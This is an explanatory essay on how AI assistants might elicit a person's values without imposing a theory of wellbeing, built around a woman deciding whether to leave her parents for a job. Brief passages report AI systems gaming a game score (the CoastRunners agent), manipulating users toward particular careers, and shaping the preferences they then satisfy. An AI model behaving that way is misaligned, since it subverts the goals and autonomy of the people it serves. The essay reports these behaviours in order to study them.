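# Eliciting human values without imposing a fixed conception of the good

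## What does it mean to learn someone's values without deciding what is good for them?

AI value alignment aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides this work into a technical part (how to build a chosen aim into a machine) and a normative part (which aim to choose). The normative part comes up whenever someone asks a chatbot for help with a decision about their own life. Its designers can start from a theory of wellbeing, a general account of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it, and have the system steer every user towards such a life, or they can have it find out what each user cares about and help with that. Finding this out is usually called elicitation, a term for any procedure that gets people to express what they want or value so that someone else can act on it.

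Suppose a woman lives with her ageing parents, and an employer in another city offers her a job with higher pay and more interesting work. Her parents manage on most days, but not all. She has two weeks to decide, and she describes the situation to an AI assistant and asks for help. How the assistant responds depends a good deal on what its designers understood "help" to mean.

Suppose the designers built the assistant to maximise a wellbeing score. It estimates how the woman would fare in each city on measures that might include income, health, time with friends and her own reports of satisfaction, and recommends the city with the higher total. Nobody can measure wellbeing directly, so the designers must use proxies. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, point out that the convenient ones are often poor. Income is easy to record but often fails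 to translate into satisfaction with life. Even illness, which researchers had expected to track wellbeing closely towards the end of life, accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported wellbeing in one study they cite. The weights matter as much as the measures. The assistant would recommend the new city if the score gave most weight to income, and staying at home if it gave most weight to time with family, so the designers largely determine its recommendation when they choose the weights.

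A different team might build an assistant that predicts what she would choose and then helps her do it. A common model for this, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise, goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here c is an option, U(c) is its utility (a number for how strongly she prefers it), E is the expected value, and β measures how reliably she picks the option she prefers. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the option she prefers. Say she has turned down two posts elsewhere, and the assistant infers a utility of 2 for staying and 1 for leaving, with β = 1. The probability that she stays is then e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%, and the assistant drafts a polite refusal to the employer.

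However, the prediction depends only on the product of β and U. If staying has a utility of 1, leaving has a utility of 2, and β is −1, the predicted probability that she stays is again 73%. This second woman usually does what she likes less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a system cannot rule out such readings from behaviour alone, even if it favours simpler explanations. The reading is absurd as a description of people in general, but less so for somebody who has spent years doing what her family expects.

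Another assistant asks what attracts her about the post, what she thinks she would be giving up, and who else could look in on her parents. It finds out what home care costs, then leaves the decision with her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly describe a good assistant as one that does not presume to be certain of a person's preferences, recognises that some choices are hard, and helps her make a better-informed choice while remaining agnostic about which option is best. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar assistants, called "value-stewardship agents". When a user mentions healthy living, for example, the agent checks whether she cares about her blood test results or about vitality and the enjoyment of moving around, rather than immediately trying to improve the results.

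### Preference, need, value and conception of the good

People use these words loosely, and the differences between the three assistants are hard to state without tightening them.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, whatever the reason for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the concept "thin" because it conveys only that one thing is better than another. They also note that writers use the word for at least three things: a disposition to choose an option, a liking for it, and an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. These can differ within one person. The woman may be disposed to stay, like the thought of leaving, and judge on balance that she ought to wait a year.

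A value is a standard that guides a person's choices because it matters to her in itself. Edelman and colleagues adopt a definition from Klingefjord and others, who treat values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". If she wants a higher salary to pay for a carer, the salary is instrumental, but being someone her parents can rely on probably matters to her in itself. Values also tend to be "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Calling an act loyal, for example, describes the kind of act it is and expresses approval of it.

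The difference matters in practice when the options change. Suppose the employer says she could work from home two days a week. An assistant that knows only that she ranks staying above leaving can't judge the new arrangement, because it isn't in the ranking. If the assistant knows she wants to be there when her father has a bad night, it can at least ask which nights those are.

A person needs something if going without it harms her, whether or not she wants it. The woman needs sleep, and she may need some rest from caregiving even if she would never ask for it. Her parents have needs too, which complicates the task of any assistant built to serve her alone.

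A conception of the good is wider than any of these. It is a person's or a tradition's view of what makes a life worth living, and it usually ranks many values. She may have grown up believing that looking after one's parents is central to a decent life. A colleague may think that wasting a talent is close to a sin. Gabriel mentions the *ubuntu* philosophy of sub-Saharan Africa, in which a person is a person through other persons. Someone who holds that view may not see the woman's problem as a trade-off between her own good and her family's.

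### What the theories of wellbeing would advise

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean more than health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what is useful to her or morally good about her. The standard classification divides theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, longer and more intense experiences count for more. A Benthamite adviser would therefore want to forecast how much the woman will enjoy the work and for how many years, how guilty she will feel on Sunday evenings, and whether that sort of guilt fades. John Stuart Mill added that some pleasures are higher in quality, and left the ranking to people who have tried both kinds. This is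 little help to the woman because she has tried only one of the two lives.

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. A person could plug into it for life and have whatever experiences she liked, without knowing that they were unreal. Many people think this would be a bad choice, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. In a milder version, the woman moves, and a kind neighbour tells her every week that her parents are thriving when they aren't. On the hedonist's account, nothing has gone wrong for her because her enjoyment is intact, but she would probably disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against dismissing hedonism on the strength of one thought experiment. Hedonists can reply that people seem to get more pleasure out of life when they believe that their activities matter apart from the pleasure, so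 the intuition against the machine may itself be one that a hedonist would want people to have.

Desire theorists say that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. The view became dominant with welfare economics, because economists found choices easier to observe than feelings. What the view implies depends heavily on which wants count, and philosophers have revised their answer several times in response to counterexamples.

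If only present desires count, the woman should do whatever she most wants this evening. An angry adolescent who for a moment wants to harm himself to spite his mother would then be better off doing it. Counting desires over a whole life avoids that result, but simply adding them up would favor taking Derek Parfit's imaginary drug, which gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. The supply never runs out, so the addict satisfies a very large number of desires. Giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole solves this problem, but not that of the orphan monk. He has lived in a monastery since childhood and chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. If the woman has never lived away from her parents, her position is something like his.

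The next version of the theory counts only what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. John Rawls gave the standard counterexample, a brilliant and fully informed mathematician whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for the mathematician. Others take the case as a sign that desires don't determine what is good for a person, and they can draw on Aristotle's older argument that people want things because they think them good. The woman seems to want to be near her father because she thinks it good, rather than thinking it good because she wants it.

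Objective list theorists name goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit a person for some reason other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. The encyclopedia entry uses a case similar to the woman's, a highly paid job many miles from friends and family, to show that people can and do weigh one component of wellbeing against another. But the list itself doesn't include weights, so an adviser who lists both achievement and close relationships still has to decide how much of one makes up for losing the other, and two advisers with identical lists could recommend different cities to her. Critics also find such theories élitist, since they imply that things can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some defenders answer by adding autonomy to the list, so that living by her own informed reflection is part of what is good for her. Others count an item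 only if she also enjoys or wants it.

Accepting any of these theories does not commit one to steering her. According to the encyclopedia entry, a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications. Someone could hold a very demanding view of the good life and still believe that nobody may interfere with how she lives. Paternalism goes beyond holding such a theory, because it means overriding or steering a person's choice for her own good. The scoring assistant becomes paternalistic when it turns its estimate into a recommendation designed to influence her choice.

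### Gabriel's list of targets

Gabriel sets out six things an AI system could align with. He discusses them mainly for one person and one machine, so they are easy to apply to the woman's case.

| Target | What the assistant does for her | A difficulty Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | She asks for an acceptance letter and it writes one | Literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
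| Expressed intentions | It grasps that she wants to keep the offer open until she has spoken to her parents | Intentions can rest on mistakes or aim at harm |
| Revealed preferences | It infers from the posts she has refused that she would rather stay | People choose things that harm them, and their behaviour is weak evidence about situations they have rarely faced |
| Informed preferences | It works out what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts | Someone has to correct the observed preferences, and full information is compatible with self-destructive ends |
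| Interests or wellbeing | It does what is objectively best for her | Her interest does not settle what she owes to others |
| Values | It does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | People disagree about which values to use and who may choose them |

The order is a rough progression in which each target answers an objection to an earlier one. Following instructions literally causes problems in practice as well as in fables. An AI agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game *CoastRunners* went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Systems that follow a person's intentions avoid this, but people don't form intentions about every situation. The woman, for example, has formed none about what should happen if her mother falls ill in March. Revealed preferences fill some of these gaps and have the advantage of being observable. But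 they also include malicious wishes and wishes about how other people should live, and they may be adaptive, meaning that she has adjusted them to fit narrow or unjust options.

Gabriel thinks that an AI system should not act against people's interests, and he regards this as a rough boundary on acceptable development. But he objects that a person's interests leave open how to weigh her claims against those of others, including, in the present case, two people who live in the same house. He ends up favouring values because moral principles can combine several of the targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to act as they wish so long as they do not harm anyone else.

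In Gabriel's list, "values" has a narrower meaning than it did above. It refers to the moral standards that govern what the machine may do, not to the criteria the woman chooses by. An assistant could learn her criteria in detail while its developers, or a public process, decided what it may do with them.

### Why neither simple target satisfies its critics

Critics can object to the scoring assistant without showing that its theory of wellbeing is false. Gabriel borrows from Rawls the "fact of reasonable pluralism", the observation that people who reason carefully and in good faith still hold contrasting beliefs about how to live. Even a designer who had found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues therefore advise developers of assistants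 not to impose a universalist conception of wellbeing and to allow for differences between cultures and groups.

The disagreement is arguably smaller than this suggests, as Gabriel himself says. Most people accept a core of wellbeing that includes health, security, education, relationships, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. That core would be enough to justify an assistant in refusing to help the woman go without sleep for a year. It helps much less with the choice she has actually brought, because both cities offer most of these goods and the dispute is about how to rank them. There are still serious defences of a wellbeing target, based partly on doubts about whether any method can avoid taking sides.

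The predicting assistant works from a record of the woman's behaviour, so it only seems to avoid the problem by taking her as she is. Edelman and colleagues argue that such a record mixes values with impulse, social pressure, addiction and passing fashion, and doesn't show which is which. They note that putting career before relationships looks the same whether the choice came from ambition or from pressure. Likewise, the woman may have refused both times out of devotion, because her aunts would have talked, or because the forms were long and due on a Friday.

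Economists and philosophers have tried to correct the record of people's choices by leaving out those made under conditions such as addiction, adjusting for known biases, or asking which preferences a person would prefer to have. Edelman and colleagues reply that each correction relies on a judgement from outside the preferences, about which conditions disqualify a choice or how much information is full information. Their reply is strong in this case because so much depends on how family pressure is treated. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that the norms and wishes of others sometimes help make up what a person cares about, as in a parent's concern for a child, but can also be oppressive. A designer therefore takes a view of what a daughter is whether they filter out the parents' expectations as noise or leave them in.

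Prediction is also difficult when a person may not have formed a preference yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when values are very different in kind, a person may have a "preferential gap", in which she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Their example is a choice between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. A single utility number cannot represent such a gap. The 73% figure for staying could reflect a settled preference, or habit where no preference exists, and an assistant that acts on it decides a question she has left open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give the example of AI systems that manipulate people into particular careers because they are programmed to rank those careers as best.

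The assistant also risks making its own predictions come true. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), preferences form partly during interaction, and an approach that checks only whether a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot tell whether the system respected a person's agency or shaped what she wants. If the assistant spends a month showing the woman attractive flats in the new city and she then decides to go, it will have satisfied a preference that it may have helped create.

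Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept prediction for narrow tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people trade cost against quality without much anguish. The predicting assistant could book the woman's train to the interview. They object to using the same method for the decision that comes after it. They suggest modelling a human decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several distinct standards, then tries to weigh those evaluations against one another, which may or may not produce a complete ranking, and then decides. Behaviour shows only the last stage. The woman mostly needs help with the first two, where she has to work out what being a good daughter requires of her, what the work would mean to her, and whether she can put these on one scale.

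An assistant that works on those stages still makes assumptions. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that one has to take a stance on what form a value has. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can put a sentence together but leaves them free to say what they like. Under one such rule, "earning more" does not count as a value if the woman wants the money for something else. This is a much weaker commitment than a theory of wellbeing, and it does not rule out either city. In their comparison of approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe the structured kind they favour as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also list as an open problem how to tell whether an assistant is genuinely helping someone with a value-laden decision or subtly manipulating her, and asking the woman which choice she would regret could be either.

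## How can an AI find out what a person wants by asking?

An assistant could ask the woman with the job offer hundreds of questions, but most would waste her time. Researchers who work on preference elicitation therefore weigh the burden of answering a question against its expected benefit, and try to ask only questions that are likely to improve the decision. *LAVOIR* (2026), which trains a model to decide when and what to ask, credits this idea to work by Howard in 1966.

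### What a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the method for assistants built on language models. The assistant starts with a set of hypotheses about what the person wants and gives each one a probability. It also needs a utility for each action under each hypothesis. For each question it might ask, it estimates how likely each answer is, how that answer would change the probabilities, and which action would then be best. The value of information of a question q is the expected improvement:

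VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b stands for the current probabilities, b_y for the probabilities after answer y, and V for the expected utility of the best action. The assistant subtracts an amount for the person's time and effort from each question's value, asks the question with the highest net value, uses the answer to update its probabilities, and repeats. It stops asking and acts when no question has a positive net value.

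The woman's case is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the assistant will draft one letter to the employer, either accepting or declining, and thinks two hypotheses are equally likely.

| | Take the post | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| She chiefly wants the work | 10 | 2 |
| She chiefly wants to be near her parents | 0 | 8 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, taking the post has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and staying has ½ × 2 + ½ × 8 = 5. If it asks which matters more to her and her answer is perfectly reliable, it will always draft the right letter, and the expected utility rises to ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9, a gain of 4.

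People don't always say accurately what they want, especially when they are tired or a parent might overhear. Suppose her answer is right 80% of the time. If she says "the work", accepting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If she says "my parents", declining is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. The two answers are equally likely, so asking yields an average of 7.4, which is 2.4 more than choosing without asking.

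A second question of the same quality has no value, because neither answer would change what the assistant does. If she has said "the work" and says it again, the probability that she wants the work rises from 80% to 94%, and the assistant accepts as before. If she now says "my parents", the probability falls back to 50%, where the two letters are equally good and the assistant has no reason to switch. The question would still reduce the assistant's uncertainty by about 0.18 bits on average, and many systems choose questions by this measure, called information gain. *APRICOT* (2024), a planner for robots, picks the yes-or-no question with the highest information gain. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object that a question can score well on this measure without helping with the task. There can be other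 reasons to ask a question, and a decent assistant might ask how her father is. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) mentions politeness and the effect on a relationship.

Value of information can miss useful questions when an assistant considers only one at a time. Two follow-up questions together would be worth about 0.77, provided her errors on them are unrelated, because 16% of the time both answers would contradict her first one and the assistant would change the letter. An assistant that looks only one question ahead never considers the two together. Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both accept this kind of limit because planning a whole conversation exactly is intractable.

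The method works well when someone can define success. Dong and colleagues tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a set of tasks where a correct diagnosis scored ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, it reached a utility of 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best alternative, which kept asking questions until its confidence passed a threshold.

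For the woman, though, the scores in the table are guesses by a designer or a language model about how much each outcome would matter to her. If the table scored staying at 4 instead of 8 for someone who wants to be near her parents, the assistant would accept the post unless it asked. An elicitation procedure can therefore favour one city before the conversation starts.

### A value that is missing from the list

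Suppose both hypotheses are wrong, and the woman cares most about fairness between herself and her brother, who lives ten minutes from their parents and has never taken a turn. She then needs a letter asking the employer for a two-month delay so that the family can divide the work.

The assistant updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicts the answer. A value that is not on the list has a probability of zero, and it stays at zero whatever she says. Meanwhile the assistant becomes more confident in a value that is on the list. When it asks her in various ways whether the work or her parents matter more, she says "the work" six times in ten, because neither is quite what she values. The assistant assumes her answers are 80% reliable, so each such answer multiplies the odds in favour of the work by four and each opposite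 answer divides them by four. After ten questions the odds are 16 to 1, and after a hundred with the same split they are over a trillion to one.

*LAVOIR* points out that the value of any question falls to zero as a well-calibrated model becomes certain. The same happens with this badly calibrated model, so it stops asking and accepts a post she wanted to put off.

A careful designer could reserve some probability for "something else". If that hypothesis predicts an even split between the two answers, a long run of answers that split six to four will favour it heavily. This would show that the assistant's list is inadequate, but not what is missing from it. The assistant could ask any number of questions about work and parents, and the brother still wouldn't come up unless she could give an answer that the designer didn't write.

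### Questions from a language model

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the questions and read answers in ordinary prose. They wanted to clarify ambiguous requests. For example, a reader who enjoys articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or want a better serve, and a few sample articles won't show which. In their experiments, GPT-4 either invented examples for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions such as what hobbies someone has and why they like them.

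The researchers recruited 388 people for three tasks about which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of characters should count as valid email addresses. Each person spent up to five minutes on the questions and then judged new cases. GPT-4 predicted those judgements from the transcript. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences without help. In the article task, two further groups labelled existing articles, which the researchers chose at random for one group and for variety for the other.

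Asking worked better than having no information in all three tasks, although for email addresses only the invented examples gave a statistically significant gain. Questions did better than the unaided paragraph in only 6 of 10 comparisons of final accuracy, and in 7 of 10 when speed counted too. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph in every task, but the bread study was too small to show a statistically significant difference. Open questions did particularly well compared with labelling articles. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and their later judgements showed no sign that the conversation had shifted their preferences. This is decent evidence that a model can ask useful questions, but it is rather weak for moral matters, which are closest to the woman's problem.

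Some of the individual answers are more instructive than the averages. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". People can leave things out of a description of their own rules without noticing. Another participant said that stealing bread from a large company to feed a family was acceptable, but added that doing it to get back at the company would be a problem. The question called for a yes or no and had not mentioned revenge, but the participant could raise it because the format allowed answers in their own words. Similarly, if the assistant asked the woman what would have to be settled before she could leave with an easy mind, she might well mention her brother.

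Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-Constructing Alignment* that values are often tacit, meaning that they guide what people do but are hard to put into words. One response is to interview people and end with a values card, a short written statement of one value. GPT-4 had been told only to ask whatever would be most informative, with no method for calculating what that was. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) supplied one in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. A statistical procedure chooses the question, and a language model extracts the relevant features and puts the question into words. In their user studies, this combination did better than existing statistical or language-model methods.

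Nguyen-Hien and colleagues open up the list further. In their assistant, a language model proposes hypotheses in plain sentences, scores them against the conversation so far, and keeps or drops them as the conversation continues. "She wants her brother to do his share" could be added at the fifth message. That would happen only if she hinted at it or the model generated it, but this is still better than a list that can never include it.

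### Training models to ask

Language models often don't ask clarifying questions, even when they are capable of asking good ones. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying behaviour as scarce in practice, despite several training methods meant to encourage it. Giving a model more time to think doesn't seem to help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

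*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes one method for training a model to ask general questions before specific ones. The researchers had a large model order the contents of film viewers' written profiles from general to specific and write a question for each item. They then deleted the items one at a time, starting with the most specific, until each profile was empty. A smaller model learned to reverse this process by producing, from a partly empty profile, the question that would recover the next item. It therefore learned to ask about genres before directors and special effects. Over conversations of up to ten questions, training raised the overlap between the recovered and original profiles from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, two standard measures of text similarity.

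In those conversations, a second language model with access to the full profile answered the questions in place of a real film viewer. The scores also improved when the researchers trained that model to answer better. The set-up assumes that the preferences are written down before anyone asks, which is a fair simplification for someone with a long history of film ratings. The woman has no such record, and she may still be undecided about some of what she wants.

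Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also relied on a simulated user. Their assistant, with no special training, satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences on a benchmark of household tasks. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. Their assistant also did about 6% better than one that always asked. As a precaution, they gave the assistant a model of the user that differed from the simulator. How much one can conclude from simulated users depends on the subject. When Li and colleagues replaced their participants with invented personas, the results matched those from real people for articles and email addresses but not for moral reasoning.

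*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) offers a way to tell whether a question was worth asking. Its benchmark consists of planning problems in which another party holds facts that the assistant lacks, and a solver computes how much worse the plan could be without each fact. It also includes, as controls, facts that don't change the plan. This method doesn't rely on annotators' opinions, but it works only for decisions that someone can write as an optimisation problem.

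### Preference models that people can edit

An assistant can also use a person's knowledge of herself by asking her to correct its conclusions. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, start from the fact that any two options differ in countless ways. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, people assume that small classes influenced the choice and that alphabetical order did not, but a standard statistical model of preferences treats every difference as a possible reason.

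Their method has a language model write reasons for choosing each of many options, then condenses the reasons into a short list of named dimensions. Examples are privacy and respect for tradition for moral dilemmas, and emotional depth and suspense for films. In the experiments, each participant made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what the model had inferred. They could confirm or remove each statement or, in another version, move it along a five-step scale that ended in "love".

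One group of 450 people judged dilemmas, and another group of 449 chose films. Limiting the model to ten named dimensions, rather than ten random ones, improved its predictions of further choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. For dilemmas, confirming and removing statements added another 4.5 points, and the scale added 2.3. For films, the scale added 2.6, but confirming and removing statements did not improve predictions (−0.7, well within chance). The film group still clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included their corrections.

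So a person's approval of a profile is poor evidence that the profile predicts what she will choose. The woman might confirm "family comes first" because she likes to think of herself that way. However, the corrections helped most when the model had data on few choices, so they may help with a decision like whether to leave her parents, which nobody makes many times.

Other projects store the whole profile as text. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes profiles that let users delete a wrongly inferred dislike or add a new interest, and *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) presents a research tool that lets users switch off or rewrite what a model has inferred from their papers. *CLEAR* (2026) gives a user's edit lasting precedence throughout an existing recommendation system. In a text profile, the woman could delete "prefers to stay", which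 the assistant had inferred from her two refusals, and write that one of the forms had been due on a Friday. She could also add a line about her brother, which a scale with ten fixed dimensions would not allow.

### Watching what people do

Questions take time, and people forget things or describe themselves badly. Behaviour can reveal some of what they leave out. The attempt to work out someone's goals from their actions is called inverse reinforcement learning, and assistance games combine it with asking. In an assistance game, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapt from work by Hadfield-Menell and others in 2016, a person and an assistant share one reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The assistant treats everything she does as evidence. Its probability for each possible goal θ changes according to

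b_new(θ) ∝ b_old(θ) · π(a | s, θ)

where π, the user model, gives the probability that a person with goal θ would do or say a in situation s. An answer, a refusal and a correction all go into the same formula.

This affects whether the assistant should ask. If it drafts a letter to the employer and the woman can read it before it goes out, her edits show what she wants and take her little effort, so drafting may be better than asking first. If the assistant is about to send the letter, it should ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their assistant made this adjustment in a question-answering task, where it often didn't ask when the user could easily correct its mistakes.

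Behaviour and speech each leave out different information about what a person wants. The woman's two refusals give the assistant little evidence about how she would view an offer with two days of home working. She can tell it now what she thinks of that arrangement, though her answer may be wrong. To interpret either kind of evidence, the assistant needs π, a description of how people with a given goal behave, including the mistakes they make. It cannot learn π from behaviour alone.

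### Why behaviour does not separate goals from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the argument for this. It describes a person by a reward function R, which scores how much she wants each thing, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases and errors. Her policy is what she would do in every possible situation. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation cannot help. The observer must then find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) equals the policy.

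Far too many pairs fit. For any reward function whatever, one can define a planner that produces the woman's actual behaviour regardless of what she wants. Three pairs are especially simple:

- She wants nothing, and her planner merely produces her behaviour.
- She wants precisely what she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and is perfectly irrational.

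When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a pair. Any pair that fits must contain about as much information as the policy, and each of the three odd pairs adds only a few lines to the policy. A believable account adds a good deal more, because it has to specify which biases she has, how strong they are and when they operate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include such details. A preference for short programs therefore favours the odd pairs.

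They present the claim about believable accounts as a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is short. Their point about opposites, which covers the earlier case of a negative β, requires weaker assumptions. If we take any believable pair, reverse the reward, and make the planner pursue the negative of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour is identical and the program is hardly longer.

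The opposite reading of a person's goal can also be plausible. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls a confident Bob. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that he holds the better hand. The call makes sense whether she wants to win or lose. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which she wanted, but would first have to know what each part of it meant.

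To get any further, an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The most common is Boltzmann rationality with a positive β, which rules out the possibility that the woman is perfectly irrational but misleads the observer when her mistakes are systematic. If she misses every deadline for applying elsewhere because she dreads forms, the observer will conclude that she likes living at home. Other researchers have built in particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimated these together with the person's goals, but this helps only with the biases they thought of.

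An AI can also assume that people's stated reasons show what they value. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) applied this assumption to a survey on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one choice in writing. Sometimes a person's choices and reasons conflicted, as when someone supports a policy associated with sustainability but writes only about saving money. When the researchers gave priority to the written reasons in these cases, their estimates of what people valued came closer to those of human evaluators. Choosing the participants with the largest conflicts for clarification first did no better than standard alternatives.

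Asking the woman directly doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is behaviour too. The calculation at the start of this section assumed that she would be right about herself 80% of the time. If the assistant assumes 20% instead, it takes "the work" to mean "my parents" and declines the post. The expected utility is still 7.4, and her answers can't show whether 80% or 20% is correct. In conversation, people settle this by assuming that others mostly know what they want and mostly say so. That assumption seems reasonable to build into an assistant.

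A designer's own views can still influence how reliable the assistant considers a person's answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People could easily differ in this way over why a daughter says she wants to stay with her parents. A designer who attributes her answer to family pressure will set its reliability low. If the reliability is below one half, the assistant will count each time she says she wants to stay as a further reason for her to go.

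## How can an interview get from slogans to values?

Suppose the woman answers the assistant's first question with "Family comes first". Her brother, who has never taken a turn caring for their parents, might say the same and mean it. People who agree with that sentence can behave very differently, so the assistant learns little from it about what she would look for in the job or in an arrangement for her parents.

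Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed an interview to find the values behind slogans. In their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people one at a time and writes down a value that each person recognises as their own. The participants then judge which values are wiser than others, and these judgements form a network called a moral graph. The graph represents a population because the aim was to train a chatbot for the general public. An assistant could use the interview with one person without building the graph.

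### What people attend to when they choose

The method starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thinks of values as a language for evaluating options, for example as noble or mundane. The definition quoted earlier, which describes values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental, is his. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend. The restaurant has to be open, and it should suit an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because opening hours have nothing to do with what the person wants to honour or cherish.

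This excludes much of what people say when asked for their values. In Collective Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, members of the public vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and the statements with broad support become principles for training it. The statements included "the AI should be fun", "the AI should not give advice" and "the AI should always do the right thing". Klingefjord and colleagues object that such statements mix policies, goals and vague hopes, and that two people who vote for the same one may hold different values. Single words such as "freedom" are no more informative, because people read them in different ways.

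They therefore describe a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, and call each such criterion an attentional policy. When comparing arrangements for her parents, the woman might pay attention to the distance to a hospital, the cost of a carer, how her father sounds at breakfast after a bad night, and whether her mother can hand over a task without having to ask. Some of these are constitutive, meaning that she sees paying attention to them as part of living well. Their final definition of a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

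One way to apply the test is to ask whether she would still pay attention to something if it no longer affected the outcome. If a nurse moved in next door, she would probably stop thinking about the hospital, but she would keep listening to her father at breakfast. The answer is less clear for a person whose employer has underpaid her for years, who might see proper pay as a matter of self-respect and not just as a means of buying things. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the distinction is a bit vague and don't try to defend it fully. In their study, GPT-4 had to draw the distinction during a conversation.

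This format makes it easier to tell whether two people share a value. Klingefjord and colleagues give three examples that could all be called honesty. One person attends to doubts about their own claims and to the difference between fact and speculation. Another looks for precise phrasing and for chances for the other person to speak. A third notices bodily sensations that show whether they fully endorse what they are saying. A chatbot trained on one of these would behave differently from a chatbot trained on another.

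### The interview and the card

Each participant in the study picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT, rather than a dilemma of their own, and said what the chatbot should consider in its reply. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he won't do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

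People usually began with a goal, a rule or a slogan. GPT-4 could then ask four kinds of question. Here is how they would work for the woman and her slogan, "Family comes first".

| Kind of question | When GPT-4 uses it | What it might ask the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | Usually at the start | What did you pay attention to when you turned down the last post? |
| Underlying good | The person gives a slogan or a rule | What good thing does putting family first make possible? |
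| Personal history | The person can't answer | When have you lived by this, and what did you notice then? |
| Role models | No personal story comes to mind | Whom do you admire for the way they looked after someone, and what would they notice? |

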